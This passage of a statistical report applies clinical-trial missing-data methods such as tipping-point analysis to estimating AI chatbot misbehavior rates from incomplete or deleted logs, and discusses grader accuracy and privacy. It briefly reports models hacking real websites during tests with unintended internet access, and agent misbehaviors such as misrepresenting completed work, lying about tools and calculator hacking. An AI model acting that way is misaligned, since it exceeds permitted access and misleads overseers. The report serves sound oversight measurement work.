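This gives q = 20%. The AI is often wrong, but the company knows its error rates from the rated conversations and, under the assumption, can apply them to the unrated ones. With five possible ratings and a yes-or-no reading, there are too many unknowns for a single answer. The company can then compute the lowest and highest possible average with a pair of linear programs, which find the smallest and largest values that fit a set of equations.

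Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Human annotators had rated all of them from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. Language models simulating customers set the probability that each customer would leave a rating, and the researchers hid ratings accordingly. Using the AI readings narrowed the range for the average rating from 2.05 points wide to 0.23, a reduction of about 89%. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average.

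The readings helped a lot even though they were only weakly related to the ratings, with average correlations between 0.29 and 0.39. The narrowest ranges came from yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem had been resolved. Asking the AI to imitate a particular customer worked less well. A detailed description of someone's personality can help predict their rating, but it can also reveal whether they tend to leave ratings, which undermines the assumption.

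The test's main weakness is that the missing ratings were simulated. Among conversations with the same true rating, the simulated chance of leaving a rating varied by less than 4.5 percentage points with the AI's reading. Real customers might behave differently from language models. Chen and colleagues also provide a version that lets the odds of withholding a rating vary with the AI's reading by up to a chosen factor, but it gives a wider range.

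In safety work, the missing outcome could be a careful human verdict, with a cheap automated grader supplying the reading. This could help if a company had people check only some of its stored conversations and didn't choose them at random. It can't help with deleted chats, because the equations need the share of missing conversations that the grader flags, and the grader can't read a deleted transcript.

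A company could grade every chat automatically as it ended and keep the verdict even if the user later deleted the text. But the method's assumption might then fail, because an obviously dangerous answer is easier for both the grader and the user to notice. Among equally harmful chats, users would be more likely to delete the ones the grader had flagged.

Small errors would also matter much more than they do for ratings. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful chats and wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 harmless ones. If it flagged 180 of every 100,000 deleted chats, the same equation would give a harm rate of about 100 per 100,000 among them. If its false-alarm rate on deleted chats were 150 per 100,000 instead, the harm rate would be only 38 per 100,000. To know which rate is right, the company would have to know how often the grader wrongly flags harmless chats among the deleted ones,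 which nobody can read any more.

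## Tipping-point analysis in clinical trials and for a misbehavior rate

A tipping-point analysis starts from a conclusion, such as "the misbehavior rate is below our limit", and finds how large k would have to be for that conclusion to fail. People can then debate whether k could be that large. The analysis doesn't require a cap on k, whereas a range for the true rate that relies on a cap can be wrong if the cap is wrong. Statisticians developed the method for clinical trials, where the patients who drop out are often the ones who were doing badly.

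### Why trials needed it

For years, a common way to handle a patient who left a trial was to carry their last measurement forward to the end. Suppose everyone with a certain disease loses one point a month on a memory test, whether or not they take a new drug. In a twelve-month trial, half of the people taking the drug leave after two months because of side effects, while everyone on placebo stays. Carrying scores forward gives an average loss of 7 points in the drug group (2 for those who left and 12 for those who stayed), compared with 12 in the placebo group. The drug appears to prevent 5 points of decline only because half the people taking it left before most of their decline could be measured.

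*Analyzing Sensitivity to Data Missing Not At Random (MNAR)* (Emerson, 2018) describes this method as difficult to justify scientifically or statistically. Like any method that fills in each gap only once, it also makes the error bars too narrow. A company makes the same mistake when it counts an agent run as clean because nothing had gone wrong before the transcript broke off.

Assuming that data are missing at random is usually an improvement, but it can still make a drug look better than it is. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, simulated trials of a drug that had no effect. In one scenario, 21% of the drug group and 9% of the control group dropped out, and sicker patients were more likely to leave the drug group. The standard analysis found a statistically significant difference in 51 of 100 trials.

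### What the guidance asks for

The National Research Council's 2010 report, written by a panel that included Emerson, recommends that every trial report show how much its findings depend on assumptions about missing data. The panel wanted those assumptions to be easy to understand, and noted that only medical knowledge, not the data, can justify them.

The panel found no consensus on how to turn a set of such results into one decision, and described three options. Researchers can report the range of results across all plausible assumptions. They can do a tipping-point analysis, which means finding the assumptions that would overturn the main conclusion and treating the conclusion as doubtful if any of them are plausible. Or, if they have reliable prior knowledge, they can average the results over the different assumptions.

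ICH names tipping-point analysis in E9(R1), its guideline on estimands. It asks researchers to plan the sensitivity analysis in advance, keep the estimand the same, and state which assumptions they are changing. If they change several at once, they may not be able to tell which one made the difference. The trial report should also distinguish planned analyses from those added after researchers saw the data. ICH warns that an estimate might not be an acceptable basis for decisions if researchers cannot adequately explore the effect of wrong assumptions.

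To meet this standard, a developer has to change the assumption that data are missing at random and see how the estimate changes. Comparing reweighting with imputation isn't enough, because both rely on that assumption.

### Selection models and pattern-mixture models

There are two main ways to write down a departure from "missing at random". Both describe how the outcome, Y, is related to whether a record survives, R, but they divide up the problem differently:

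selection model: P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

pattern-mixture model: P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

In a selection model, the analyst makes an assumption about how the outcome affects the chance of going missing. The National Research Council does this with log-odds. (The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) With Y = 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, the model is:

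log-odds of going missing = h + α × Y

The analyst chooses α, and the data then determine h. If α is zero, harmful and harmless conversations are equally likely to disappear. For any other value, the analyst can estimate the true rate with inverse-probability weights that depend on the outcome. For example, if half of the harmful conversations were deleted, every flagged conversation gets a weight of 2.

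In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst instead makes an assumption about what the missing conversations are like:

log-odds of harm if missing = log-odds of harm if available + Δ

When Δ is zero, missing and available conversations are equally likely to be harmful. For a rare harm, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so Δ is very close to the natural logarithm of k.

In the invented service with 1,000,000 conversations, 100 harmful ones went missing and 100 survived, so their odds of going missing were 1. For the harmless ones, the odds were 99,980 to 899,820, or about 1/9. The odds ratio is therefore 9, and α is log 9, or about 2.2. Comparing the odds of harm in the missing and surviving groups gives the same ratio, so Δ is also about 2.2. These two odds ratios are always equal for a yes-or-no outcome with no other variables, whereas the corresponding probability ratios, the deletion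 ratio of 5 and the k of 9, differ and are easy to confuse. In more complicated analyses, the two kinds of model can give different estimates.

The pattern-mixture version is easier to discuss because a safety team can ask colleagues whether deleted chats could be three times as likely as retained chats to contain dangerous advice, while few people have an opinion about the coefficient in a model of deletion. The National Research Council also notes that analysts can set up a pattern-mixture model so that it fits the observed data equally well for every value of Δ, so they need to check the fit only once. Selection models make it easier to include many facts about each record, such as topic, account type and length. They are also the natural choice when the evidence is about users' behavior, such as survey responses on how often they delete bad answers.

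### Delta adjustment and the search for the tipping point

CAMIS, a project that compares statistical software, works through the method in CAMIS's *R Tipping Point (Delta Adjustment)*, using data from a real antidepressant trial. Patients rated on a depression scale took either the drug or a placebo for six weeks. In the drug group, 20 of 84 stopped treatment early, as did 23 of 88 on placebo, and the trial has no scores for any of them after that. The search has four steps:

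1. Fill in the missing scores many times, assuming they are missing at random.
2. Make every filled-in score in the drug group worse by a fixed amount, delta, and leave the placebo group alone.
3. Estimate the drug's effect in each completed dataset and combine the results.
4. Increase delta and repeat until the conclusion changes.

| Delta (points worse) | Drug's advantage over placebo (points) | p-value |
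|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.17 |

The result stops being statistically significant at a delta of about 2.3 points. Each point of delta reduces the estimated advantage by about 0.24, because about 24% of the drug group's final scores are missing. At that rate, a delta of about 11.5 would remove the advantage entirely. The trial therefore has one tipping point for "the drug has a statistically significant benefit" and a much higher one for "the drug looks better than placebo", so researchers have to specify which conclusion they are testing.

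Analysts can also shift both groups at once. Xu (2026), in *A Statistical Programmer’s Guide to Tipping Point Analysis in SAS*, varies the shift separately for treatment and placebo and shows the results as a heatmap, a grid of colored squares where the tipping points form a boundary. Xu also makes the shift grow with the time since a patient left. For example, if the shift were half a point a week, someone who left after week 4 would score 2 points worse at week 8 and 4 points worse at week 12.

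More flexible tipping-point analyses need more assumptions, and researchers cannot check any of them against the data. Emerson advises against making up many numbers to arrive at one that is also made up.

### Reference-based imputation

A delta of 2.3 points means little without something to compare it with. Reference-based imputation provides a comparison by assuming that people who left the drug group went on to do about as well as the placebo group, which is the reference. The method has several versions, which differ in how quickly the drug's benefit disappears. CAMIS tried three on the antidepressant data:

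| Assumption about people who left the drug group | Drug's advantage (points) | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing at random: they do as well as similar people who stayed on the drug | 2.8 | 0.013 |
| Copy increments: they keep the benefit they had, then change as the placebo group does | 2.5 | 0.027 |
| Copy reference: they do as well as if they had been on placebo from the start | 2.4 | 0.032 |
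| Jump to reference: they lose the benefit at once | 2.1 | 0.061 |

Under the last assumption, the drug's benefit is no longer significant. CAMIS observes that the analysis starting from "missing at random" needs the largest delta to tip, and takes this as a sign that it is the most robust. But it needs the largest delta because it starts from the assumption kindest to the drug. If people who stop taking an antidepressant lose its benefit fairly quickly, which is hardly a far-fetched idea, this trial's evidence is borderline. (If the estimand is how patients would have done had they all kept taking the drug, jump to reference is the wrong comparison.)

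### CodeBreaK 200

A tipping-point analysis played a part in a public dispute over sotorasib, Amgen's pill for a form of lung cancer. Amgen ran a trial called CodeBreaK 200 to support full US approval of the drug, with 171 patients randomly assigned to sotorasib and 174 to docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. Everyone knew which treatment they were getting, because docetaxel is given through a drip. According to an FDA briefing document (2023), 23 of the docetaxel patients (13%) never started treatment, compared with 2 of the sotorasib patients (1%).

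The main outcome was how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. Sotorasib had a hazard ratio of 0.66, so at any given time, patients on it had about a third less risk of progression or death than those on docetaxel. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 0.86. It excluded 1, which would mean no difference, so the result was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The typical patient gained only about five weeks, which is less than the roughly six weeks between scans.

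Twenty docetaxel patients had no scans after they joined, so the main analysis censored them on the first day. This amounts to assuming that they would have done as well as the docetaxel patients who stayed. The FDA worried that they were healthier than those patients, so it lowered their assumed risk in steps of 5%. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio included 1 once their assumed risk was 55% lower than that of patients still being followed.

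Another 19 docetaxel patients had switched to sotorasib before independent reviewers confirmed that their cancer had progressed. When the FDA gave both groups a lower risk, the tipping point was 50%. The FDA also had some evidence that the early switchers were healthier. After their own doctors judged that the cancer had progressed, their risk of death was 58% lower than that of 27 patients who switched later, although with so few people the true figure could be from 5% to 81%.

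In October 2023, the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 2 that the main result could not be reliably interpreted. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) lists the uneven dropout among their reasons, along with the early switching and scan readings that favored sotorasib. Many members also noted that patients on sotorasib had not lived longer overall; the hazard ratio for death was 1.01 in FDA slides. The agency later declined to grant full approval and required another study by February 2028, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Rejects NDA for Sotorasib in KRAS G12C Mutated NSCLC*. The tipping-point analysis was one of several considerations, so we can't tell whether the decision would have been different without it.

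### Versions for time until an event

In trials like this one, researchers need to fill in whether an event would have happened and when. Oodally and colleagues at Novartis and Eli Lilly divide the methods for this into two kinds.

In a model-based analysis, researchers estimate the hazard, the rate at which events happen among people who haven't yet had one. They then multiply it by a factor δ for anyone who dropped out:

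hazard after dropout = δ × estimated hazard

They draw an event time for each dropout from the new hazard, repeat this many times and combine the results. A δ above 1 gives dropouts worse outcomes, which is the stricter test for those who left the new drug's group, while for those who left the control group the stricter test is a δ below 1, which gives them better outcomes.

In a model-free analysis, researchers assign outcomes to dropouts without estimating a hazard. They might count a chosen share of the dropouts as having had the event on the day they left, or as having stayed well until the end of the study. Or they can give each dropout an outcome drawn from the best or worst results in the trial.

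Oodally and colleagues tried these methods on data they reconstructed from the published curves of two trials, CodeBreaK 200 and ExteNET. ExteNET compared the breast cancer drug neratinib with a placebo and lost more people from the drug group (5.6% against 1.8%).

| Assumption about dropouts | CodeBreaK 200 tips if docetaxel dropouts had | ExteNET tips if neratinib dropouts had |
|---|---|---|
| A different hazard | 49% lower risk | 112% higher risk |
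| Extreme outcomes for some | 19% still progression-free at the end | 11% relapsing on the day they left |
| Outcomes like the best or worst patients | Times drawn from the best 45% | Times drawn from the worst 55% |

Oodally and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages in a column because they measure different things. In ExteNET, a rough conversion suggests that tipping points of 11% and 112% are about equally demanding, although 11% looks more fragile. About 8% of neratinib patients relapsed or died during the trial. If 11% of the dropouts relapsed at once and the rest had the usual risk, about 18% of the dropouts would relapse in all, a little more than twice the usual figure. A hazard 112% higher than usual would also roughly double the proportion who relapse.

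They consider the 112% figure highly improbable, partly because by their calculation it would give dropouts more than three times the placebo group's risk. This appears to be a slip. The neratinib group had about two-thirds of the placebo group's risk, so a 112% increase would give dropouts about 1.4 times the placebo group's risk (2.12 times two-thirds). The result would hold if dropouts had the same risk as the placebo group, but it would tip if their risk were about 40% higher.

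The tipping point also depends on how the model assumes risk changes over time. In the team's simulations, switching between two common assumptions moved it by as much as 27 percentage points when they lowered the hazard and 175 when they raised it.

The model-based version also works for agent runs that stop early. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, 200 were cut off halfway, and the survival curve gave an overall misbehavior rate of 4.5%. Suppose the company wants to claim that the rate is below 6%. It has already found 40 misbehaving runs, so the claim fails if at least 20 of the 200 cut-off runs would have misbehaved later. For that to happen, their hazard would have to be about four times that of the runs that continued.

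### One model and one limit

For a single misbehavior rate, the search takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a company finds 10 harmful conversations per 100,000, 20% of its conversations are missing, and it has promised to keep the true rate below 15. All three numbers are invented. Putting them into the formula for the true rate gives:

10 × (0.8 + 0.2k) = 15, so k = 3.5

The conclusion fails if missing conversations are at least 3.5 times as likely to be harmful as observed ones. In a pattern-mixture model, that is a Δ of about 1.25 in log-odds. For any limit above the observed rate, the general formula is:

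tipping k = 1 + (limit ÷ observed rate − 1) ÷ m

Out of 1,000,000 conversations, the company still has 800,000, of which 80 are harmful. A rate of 15 per 100,000 would mean 150 harmful conversations in total, so the conclusion fails if 70 of the 200,000 missing ones were harmful. If the missing conversations were harmful at the same rate as the observed ones, 20 of them would be harmful.

Those 70 would be 47% of all harmful conversations. The company would therefore break its promise if 47% of harmful conversations and 20% of harmless ones had gone missing. This is equivalent to "k = 3.5" but sounds a good deal more likely.

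The tipping point depends heavily on how much is missing. With the same observed rate and limit:

| Missing share (m) | Tipping k | Shift in log-odds (Δ) | Share of harmful conversations that would have to be missing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 51 | 3.94 | 34% |
| 5% | 11 | 2.40 | 37% |
| 10% | 6 | 1.79 | 40% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.25 | 47% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 60% |

A company should report the last column as well as k, particularly when little is missing. If a company is missing 1% of its conversations, the missing ones would be harmful 51 times as often as the rest when a third of the people who got a harmful answer deleted it and hardly anyone else deleted anything. Someone who looked only at k would see nothing to worry about, because nobody expects a ratio that high.

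The calculation so far treats the observed rate as exact. If the company had graded 500,000 conversations and flagged 50, the approximate 95% interval for the observed rate would run from 7.2 to 12.8 per 100,000. To claim with the usual confidence that the true rate is below 15, the company would have to use 12.8 in place of the observed rate, and the tipping k would fall from 3.5 to about 1.9. Grading ten times as many conversations would raise it to about 2.9, but no sample could raise it above 3.5 unless the observed rate turned out to be lower.

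The company can also run the search on one kind of loss at a time, in keeping with ICH's advice about changing assumptions. In the invented flow account, 41.2% of conversations were missing, but 6% had been deleted. If the limit were 1.5 times the observed rate, the tipping k would be 2.2 for all missing conversations together. It would be 9.3 for deleted conversations alone, assuming the other missing conversations were like the graded ones.

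### No protocol and no second group

The arithmetic is the same for a misbehavior rate as for a clinical trial, but much of what makes the method credible in trials is missing. Before a trial starts, researchers write a protocol that sets out the outcome, the main analysis and often the assumptions they will vary. A company that sees its results before setting a limit can choose one that suits those results. If the observed rate is 10 cases per 100,000 and 20% of records are missing, the conclusion tips at k = 2 with a limit of 12, at k = 3.5 with a limit of 15 and at k = 6 with a limit of 20. Companies can prevent this by publishing the limit and the estimand before grading anything. Until a company does so, readers have good reason to be suspicious of its tipping point.

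The formula for the true rate doesn't require randomization, and the National Research Council's simplest example also estimates the average for a single group. But a second group can help reduce error. The two groups in the antidepressant trial lost similar shares of their patients, so if the dropouts in both had done worse by the same amount, the errors would have largely canceled out. An estimate for a single model doesn't have this advantage, although a comparison of two models might.

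In a trial, the placebo group also provides a reference for judging whether a shift is large, but a single model has no such group. The nearest substitute may be stored conversations that resemble the missing ones, such as those in which the user became annoyed. OpenAI's researchers found that violations were roughly twice as common in these. If all the missing conversations were like them, k would be about 2, which is below the tipping point of 3.5. But a deleted chat may be worse than one that annoyed the user, so this part of the objection remains unanswered.

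### An uncertain missing share

Researchers running a trial know exactly how many people they enrolled, while a company may have only a rough idea of how many conversations it has lost. In the example, if m could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the tipping k ranges from 6 (when m is 10%) to 2.7 (when m is 30%). The company can report the tipping point across the whole range and base its conclusion on the highest m it can't rule out. The share of harmful conversations that would have to be missing varies less, from 40% to 53%, which is another reason to report it.

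The missing share for GPT-5.4's self-harm rate is unpublished. With a hypothetical limit of twice the observed rate, the tipping point would be k = 6 if a fifth of replies were missing, or k = 2.7 if three-fifths were. A running count of conversations would answer the objection for future traffic, but not for past traffic that nobody counted.

### Users who hide on purpose

Patients who drop out of a trial are rarely trying to deceive anyone, but people who use a chatbot to plan a fraud may hide their chats on purpose. They can also learn which conversations the company samples and avoid them. If s is the share of harmful conversations that are missing, the true rate is:

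observed rate × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − s)

If 20% of conversations are missing and the rest contain 10 harmful ones per 100,000, the true rate depends on how many of the harmful conversations are missing. It would be 80 per 100,000 if 90% of them were missing and 160 if 95% were, and there is no natural point at which to stop raising the assumed percentage.

One reply is that the method still gives the right answer. If the misbehavior rate would exceed the company's limit with 47% of harmful conversations missing, and fraudsters probably hide more than that, the company can't claim to have met its limit for fraud. But the company would learn only that its estimate is unreliable, without getting a better one, so the objection stands for deliberate misuse. The objection is much weaker for mistakes that users don't notice, such as made-up facts, so a company should run the analysis separately for each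 kind of misbehavior.

### Grader errors that look like missing data

A harmful conversation goes uncounted whether a user deletes it or the grader fails to recognize it. Suppose the company's grader raises no false alarms but catches only 80% of harmful conversations. The 10 cases it found per 100,000 stored conversations imply a true rate of 12.5, and the tipping k falls from 3.5 to 2. If it catches only two-thirds, the true rate among stored conversations is already 15, and the company has reached its limit even if the missing conversations are no worse than the rest. False alarms have the opposite effect. If 4 of the 10 flagged cases were harmless and the grader missed nothing, k would have to reach 8.5 before the company hit its limit.

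This objection has a good answer, because the company still has the conversations that its grader read. People can check a sample of them, including many that the grader passed as harmless, and estimate how often the grader is wrong. The company can then correct the observed rate before it calculates the tipping point, or show how the tipping point changes with the grader's accuracy. This takes a lot of work when the harm is rare, since the checkers may have to read a great many harmless conversations to find one harmful conversation that the grader missed. It also doesn't work when the company has kept only the grader's verdicts, as it would under zero data retention.

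### Calling any tipping point implausible

Someone still has to judge whether the tipping point is believable, and a company that wants to reassure people can describe almost any tipping point as unrealistic. In the sotorasib case, Amgen and the FDA both presented tipping-point analyses, but they used different assumptions and drew opposite conclusions, as reported in Pink Sheet's *US FDA In No Hurry To Withdraw Amgen’s Lumakras Despite Negative Adcomm*. Amgen considered the FDA's assumptions too favorable to the docetaxel dropouts.

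The 49% tipping point that Oodally and colleagues found implies that the docetaxel dropouts had about a quarter less risk than patients on sotorasib. They call this unlikely because the dropouts had few other treatments available. But they write that the resulting change to the survival curve doesn't seem overly optimistic and may support the FDA's doubts. Their argument about treatments also doesn't address part of the FDA's concern, because patients who were healthier to begin with could have done better without a superior treatment.

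Showing that weighting the data barely changes the result doesn't settle the matter either. *Missing data, breakdown point* (Ober-Reynolds, 2026) discusses randomized trials in developing countries where weighting made little difference to the estimates, but where the estimates could change noticeably when researchers paid to track down people who had dropped out. (Economists often call the tipping point a "breakdown point".) For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to recover some of the missing conversations.

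Without such evidence, this is the most serious objection to using the method on chat logs. A company can restrict its own freedom by writing down, before it grades anything, the largest k it would consider believable for each kind of loss, and why. It should also accept the burden of proof, because it is claiming to be under the limit. If it had set a ceiling of 5 for k beforehand, a tipping point of 3.5 would mean it couldn't claim to be under the limit, however unlikely 3.5 might seem afterward.

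## Finding out what the missing conversations contain

A company can set an upper limit on k in advance, but it needs a reason to choose 5 rather than 2 or 20. The best evidence comes from grading some of the missing conversations while their text still exists. The company can also examine old ungraded transcripts, or conversations that people have agreed to share with researchers.

### Following up the people who didn't answer

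Postal surveys are cheap, but many people never reply. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. In a hypothetical survey, 600 of 1,000 people return the questionnaire, and 30% of them say they were ill last month. Interviewers visit a random 100 of the other 400, and 50% of those say they were ill. The estimate for all 1,000 people is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%.

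The formula for the true rate starts from the same kind of weighted average, but here the researchers have measured the last term. Because they chose at random whom to visit, they don't have to assume anything about why people failed to reply. But they need nearly all of those 100 people to talk to them. If 40 refuse, the researchers have to guess again, now about the people who refuse interviewers.

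With deleted chats, a company could avoid that difficulty because it still holds the text for a while. OpenAI, for instance, takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted ChatGPT conversation. During that time, the company could run the grader it uses on stored chats on a random sample of the deleted ones. It would count the chats graded and the number found harmful, then erase the text on the usual schedule. No AI company appears to have published such a measurement.

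The invented service has an observed rate of 11.1 per 100,000, and a tenth of its conversations are missing. Suppose users deleted all the missing ones. If the company grades 10,000 deleted conversations and finds 10 harmful, the rate among deleted conversations is 100 per 100,000 and k is about 9. Ten is a small count, so the 95% interval for k is wide, from about 4 to 17. The true rate is still narrowed to between about 15 and 28 per 100,000, compared with worst-case bounds of 10 and about 10,000.

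If the grader found no harmful chats among the 10,000, the company could be 95% confident that k was below about 2.7. If k were 2.7, 30 in every 100,000 deleted chats would be harmful, and a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none.

If the company has promised to keep the true rate below 15 per 100,000, the tipping point is k = 4.5. By the same 95% standard, we could conclude that the company had kept its promise if the sample contained at most one harmful chat. With two, we could no longer be that confident, and with ten, the company would probably have broken its promise.

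Measuring rarer harms requires larger samples. OpenAI's observed rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. If OpenAI graded one reply in each of 10,000 deleted chats and found no unsafe replies, it would know only that k, the rate in deleted chats divided by the observed rate, was below about 8. Lowering that limit to 2.7 would take about 30,000 chats.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rare failures in a simulated deployment more efficiently by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the resulting bias. Suppose that a tenth of deleted chats disappear within a minute of the last answer, and that these contain 80% of the harmful ones. If the company took half of its 10,000 chats from this group, it would find about 41 harmful chats, compared with 10 in an even sample. It would then have to weight the two groups by their real sizes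 to avoid reporting a rate about four times too high. The weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 19,000 chats drawn evenly.

Grading mistakes can distort k even if they are equally common in both pools. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 of every 100,000 harmless chats, the real rates per 100,000 in the first example would be about 6 among stored chats and 95 among deleted ones. The true k would be about 16 instead of 9, and the overall rate would be 15 per 100,000 instead of 20. The company could reduce this error by running a second, stronger grader on the flagged chats before their text expires.

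### Consent and privacy

An automatic grader keeps employees from reading the text out of curiosity, but someone who deleted a plan for leaving an abusive partner may still object to any further use of it.

A company can ask for permission to sample deleted chats through an account-wide setting, offered well before any particular chat. Asking when the user presses delete would bring back the problem the sample was meant to solve, because someone getting rid of evidence of a fraud will say no. If a fifth of the deleted chats in the example belonged to people who had opted out, the share of conversations the company knew nothing about would fall from 10% to 2%. Even if k were 30 for that 2%, the true rate would be about 25 per 100,000, so the company can respect refusals and still learn most of what it wants to know.

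Emergencies raise a harder objection. A company that keeps only totals may count a chat in which someone is in danger and be unable to respond. Keeping a way to trace the chat would let it act, but it would then be searching deleted conversations for people to act on, which users would have good reason to resent. Totals are enough to estimate a rate, so the company can leave emergencies to whatever safety checks it already runs during chats. It should tell users whether it keeps only totals or can also trace chats.

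The company could also avoid reading deleted text by grading a random sample of chats as they end, before users decide whether to keep them, and attaching a yes-or-no verdict to each. When a user deleted one of these chats, the company would add its verdict to a running total, then erase both the verdict and the text. This seems the better design, but it requires more grading: if users delete a tenth of their chats, the company has to grade about 100,000 to learn about 10,000 deleted ones. Each verdict would also stay attached to its chat for as long as the chat existed, and it could leak or end up in a lawsuit. For customers with zero data retention, the company can only check text as it passes through. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already does something similar to detect misuse.

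Other safeguards are fairly easy to add. The company could announce the study beforehand, ban the use of the sampled text for training, and let an outside auditor confirm that the text was erased on time. It could also add a small random number to each total before releasing it, so that nobody could work out the verdict on any single chat. If the count of 10 became 8 or 12, the estimate of k would change to about 7 or 11, a much smaller change than the uncertainty from sampling.

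Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had finished a report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The report is internal, so outsiders can't see how the company weighed those improvements against users' privacy.

### Grading 133 million old exchanges

Sometimes the conversations survive and only the classifier verdicts are missing. Anthropic found such a gap on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap, which the company disclosed in its risk report of August 14. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts still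 existed, but the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so there was no list of suspicious exchanges to check.

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
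| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers on purpose | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served either harmful or harmless purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

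The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker evidence about red-teaming. If none of 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts contains misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 still could. Misuse would also be easiest to hide in red-teaming, because asking for dangerous information is part of the job. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in its report that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors during this period, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

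The review's result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and the news account mentions no check of the transcripts it did not flag. A simple random check would not have helped much, because even if staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the true rate of missed cases could still have been as high as one in 1,000, or about 133,000 exchanges. They could have learned more by focusing on exchanges that mentioned biology, or by planting test messages with known answers and counting how many the model caught.

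Sonnet 5 scanned only the questions people asked. That can find people who seem to want a weapon, but estimating how often the models gave dangerous help would require grading the models' replies. The result also wouldn't carry over to ordinary users, because contractors work on assigned tasks.

Anthropic wrote that finding this gap made it think similar gaps were more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is exactly the right thing to worry about. A company can't leave a row in its flow account for a source of traffic it has forgotten, as it can for deleted chats. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026.

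Another Anthropic review had the same problem. The company had discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had unintended internet access. This happened 141,006 times, according to thezvi, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. The first search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they included a fourth incident.

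It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

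### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't rescan a company's logs or sample its deleted chats, so OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use WildChat's public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of private traffic. As in Deployment Simulation, recent OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the misbehavior rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Sheahan and Carroll describe the test in their June 2026 blog post, and Williams and colleagues report it in their paper.

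Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat and 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is better than one might expect, because the WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two to three years earlier. The method even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although that behavior didn't exist when people wrote the messages. But individual estimates could be far off. In the blog post, which covers two more models, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For an estimate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

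The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, with a few very large errors dominating the 37. WildChat unsurprisingly does badly here, since it contains little agent work. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

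These results don't show what the missing conversations contain, because the benchmark ChatGPT rates came from OpenAI's filtered logs, which leave out temporary chats and users who had opted out of data use, among others. The test therefore compares people who let OpenAI use their chats with people who let researchers publish theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that a misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 filtered ChatGPT conversations and that the estimate from WildChat is 12. The estimate would be off by a factor of 1.2 whether the rate in temporary chats was 1 per 100,000 or 1,000 per 100,000.

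WildChat would be too imprecise to reveal most of the bias from deleted chats, even if it were compared with a complete benchmark. In the million-conversation example, informative deletion made the observed rate too low by a factor of 1.8, which is smaller than WildChat's average error.

WildChat has one advantage over a company's logs. Its users agreed to share their conversations before they started chatting, so a bad answer couldn't affect that decision. But as Sheahan and Carroll point out, people who expect strangers to read a conversation may avoid sensitive subjects. The public release also leaves out toxic conversations.

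OpenAI could learn much more by repeating the comparison with temporary chats. It would grade a random sample before the chats expired and publish only how far the WildChat estimates were from the rates it found. If the errors were no larger than before, outsiders would have some reason to trust WildChat for chats they can't see.

### People who share their chats with researchers

Researchers can also recruit people and ask for their conversations. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its figures cover 3.4 million conversations with 65,689 adults, and it publishes only totals.

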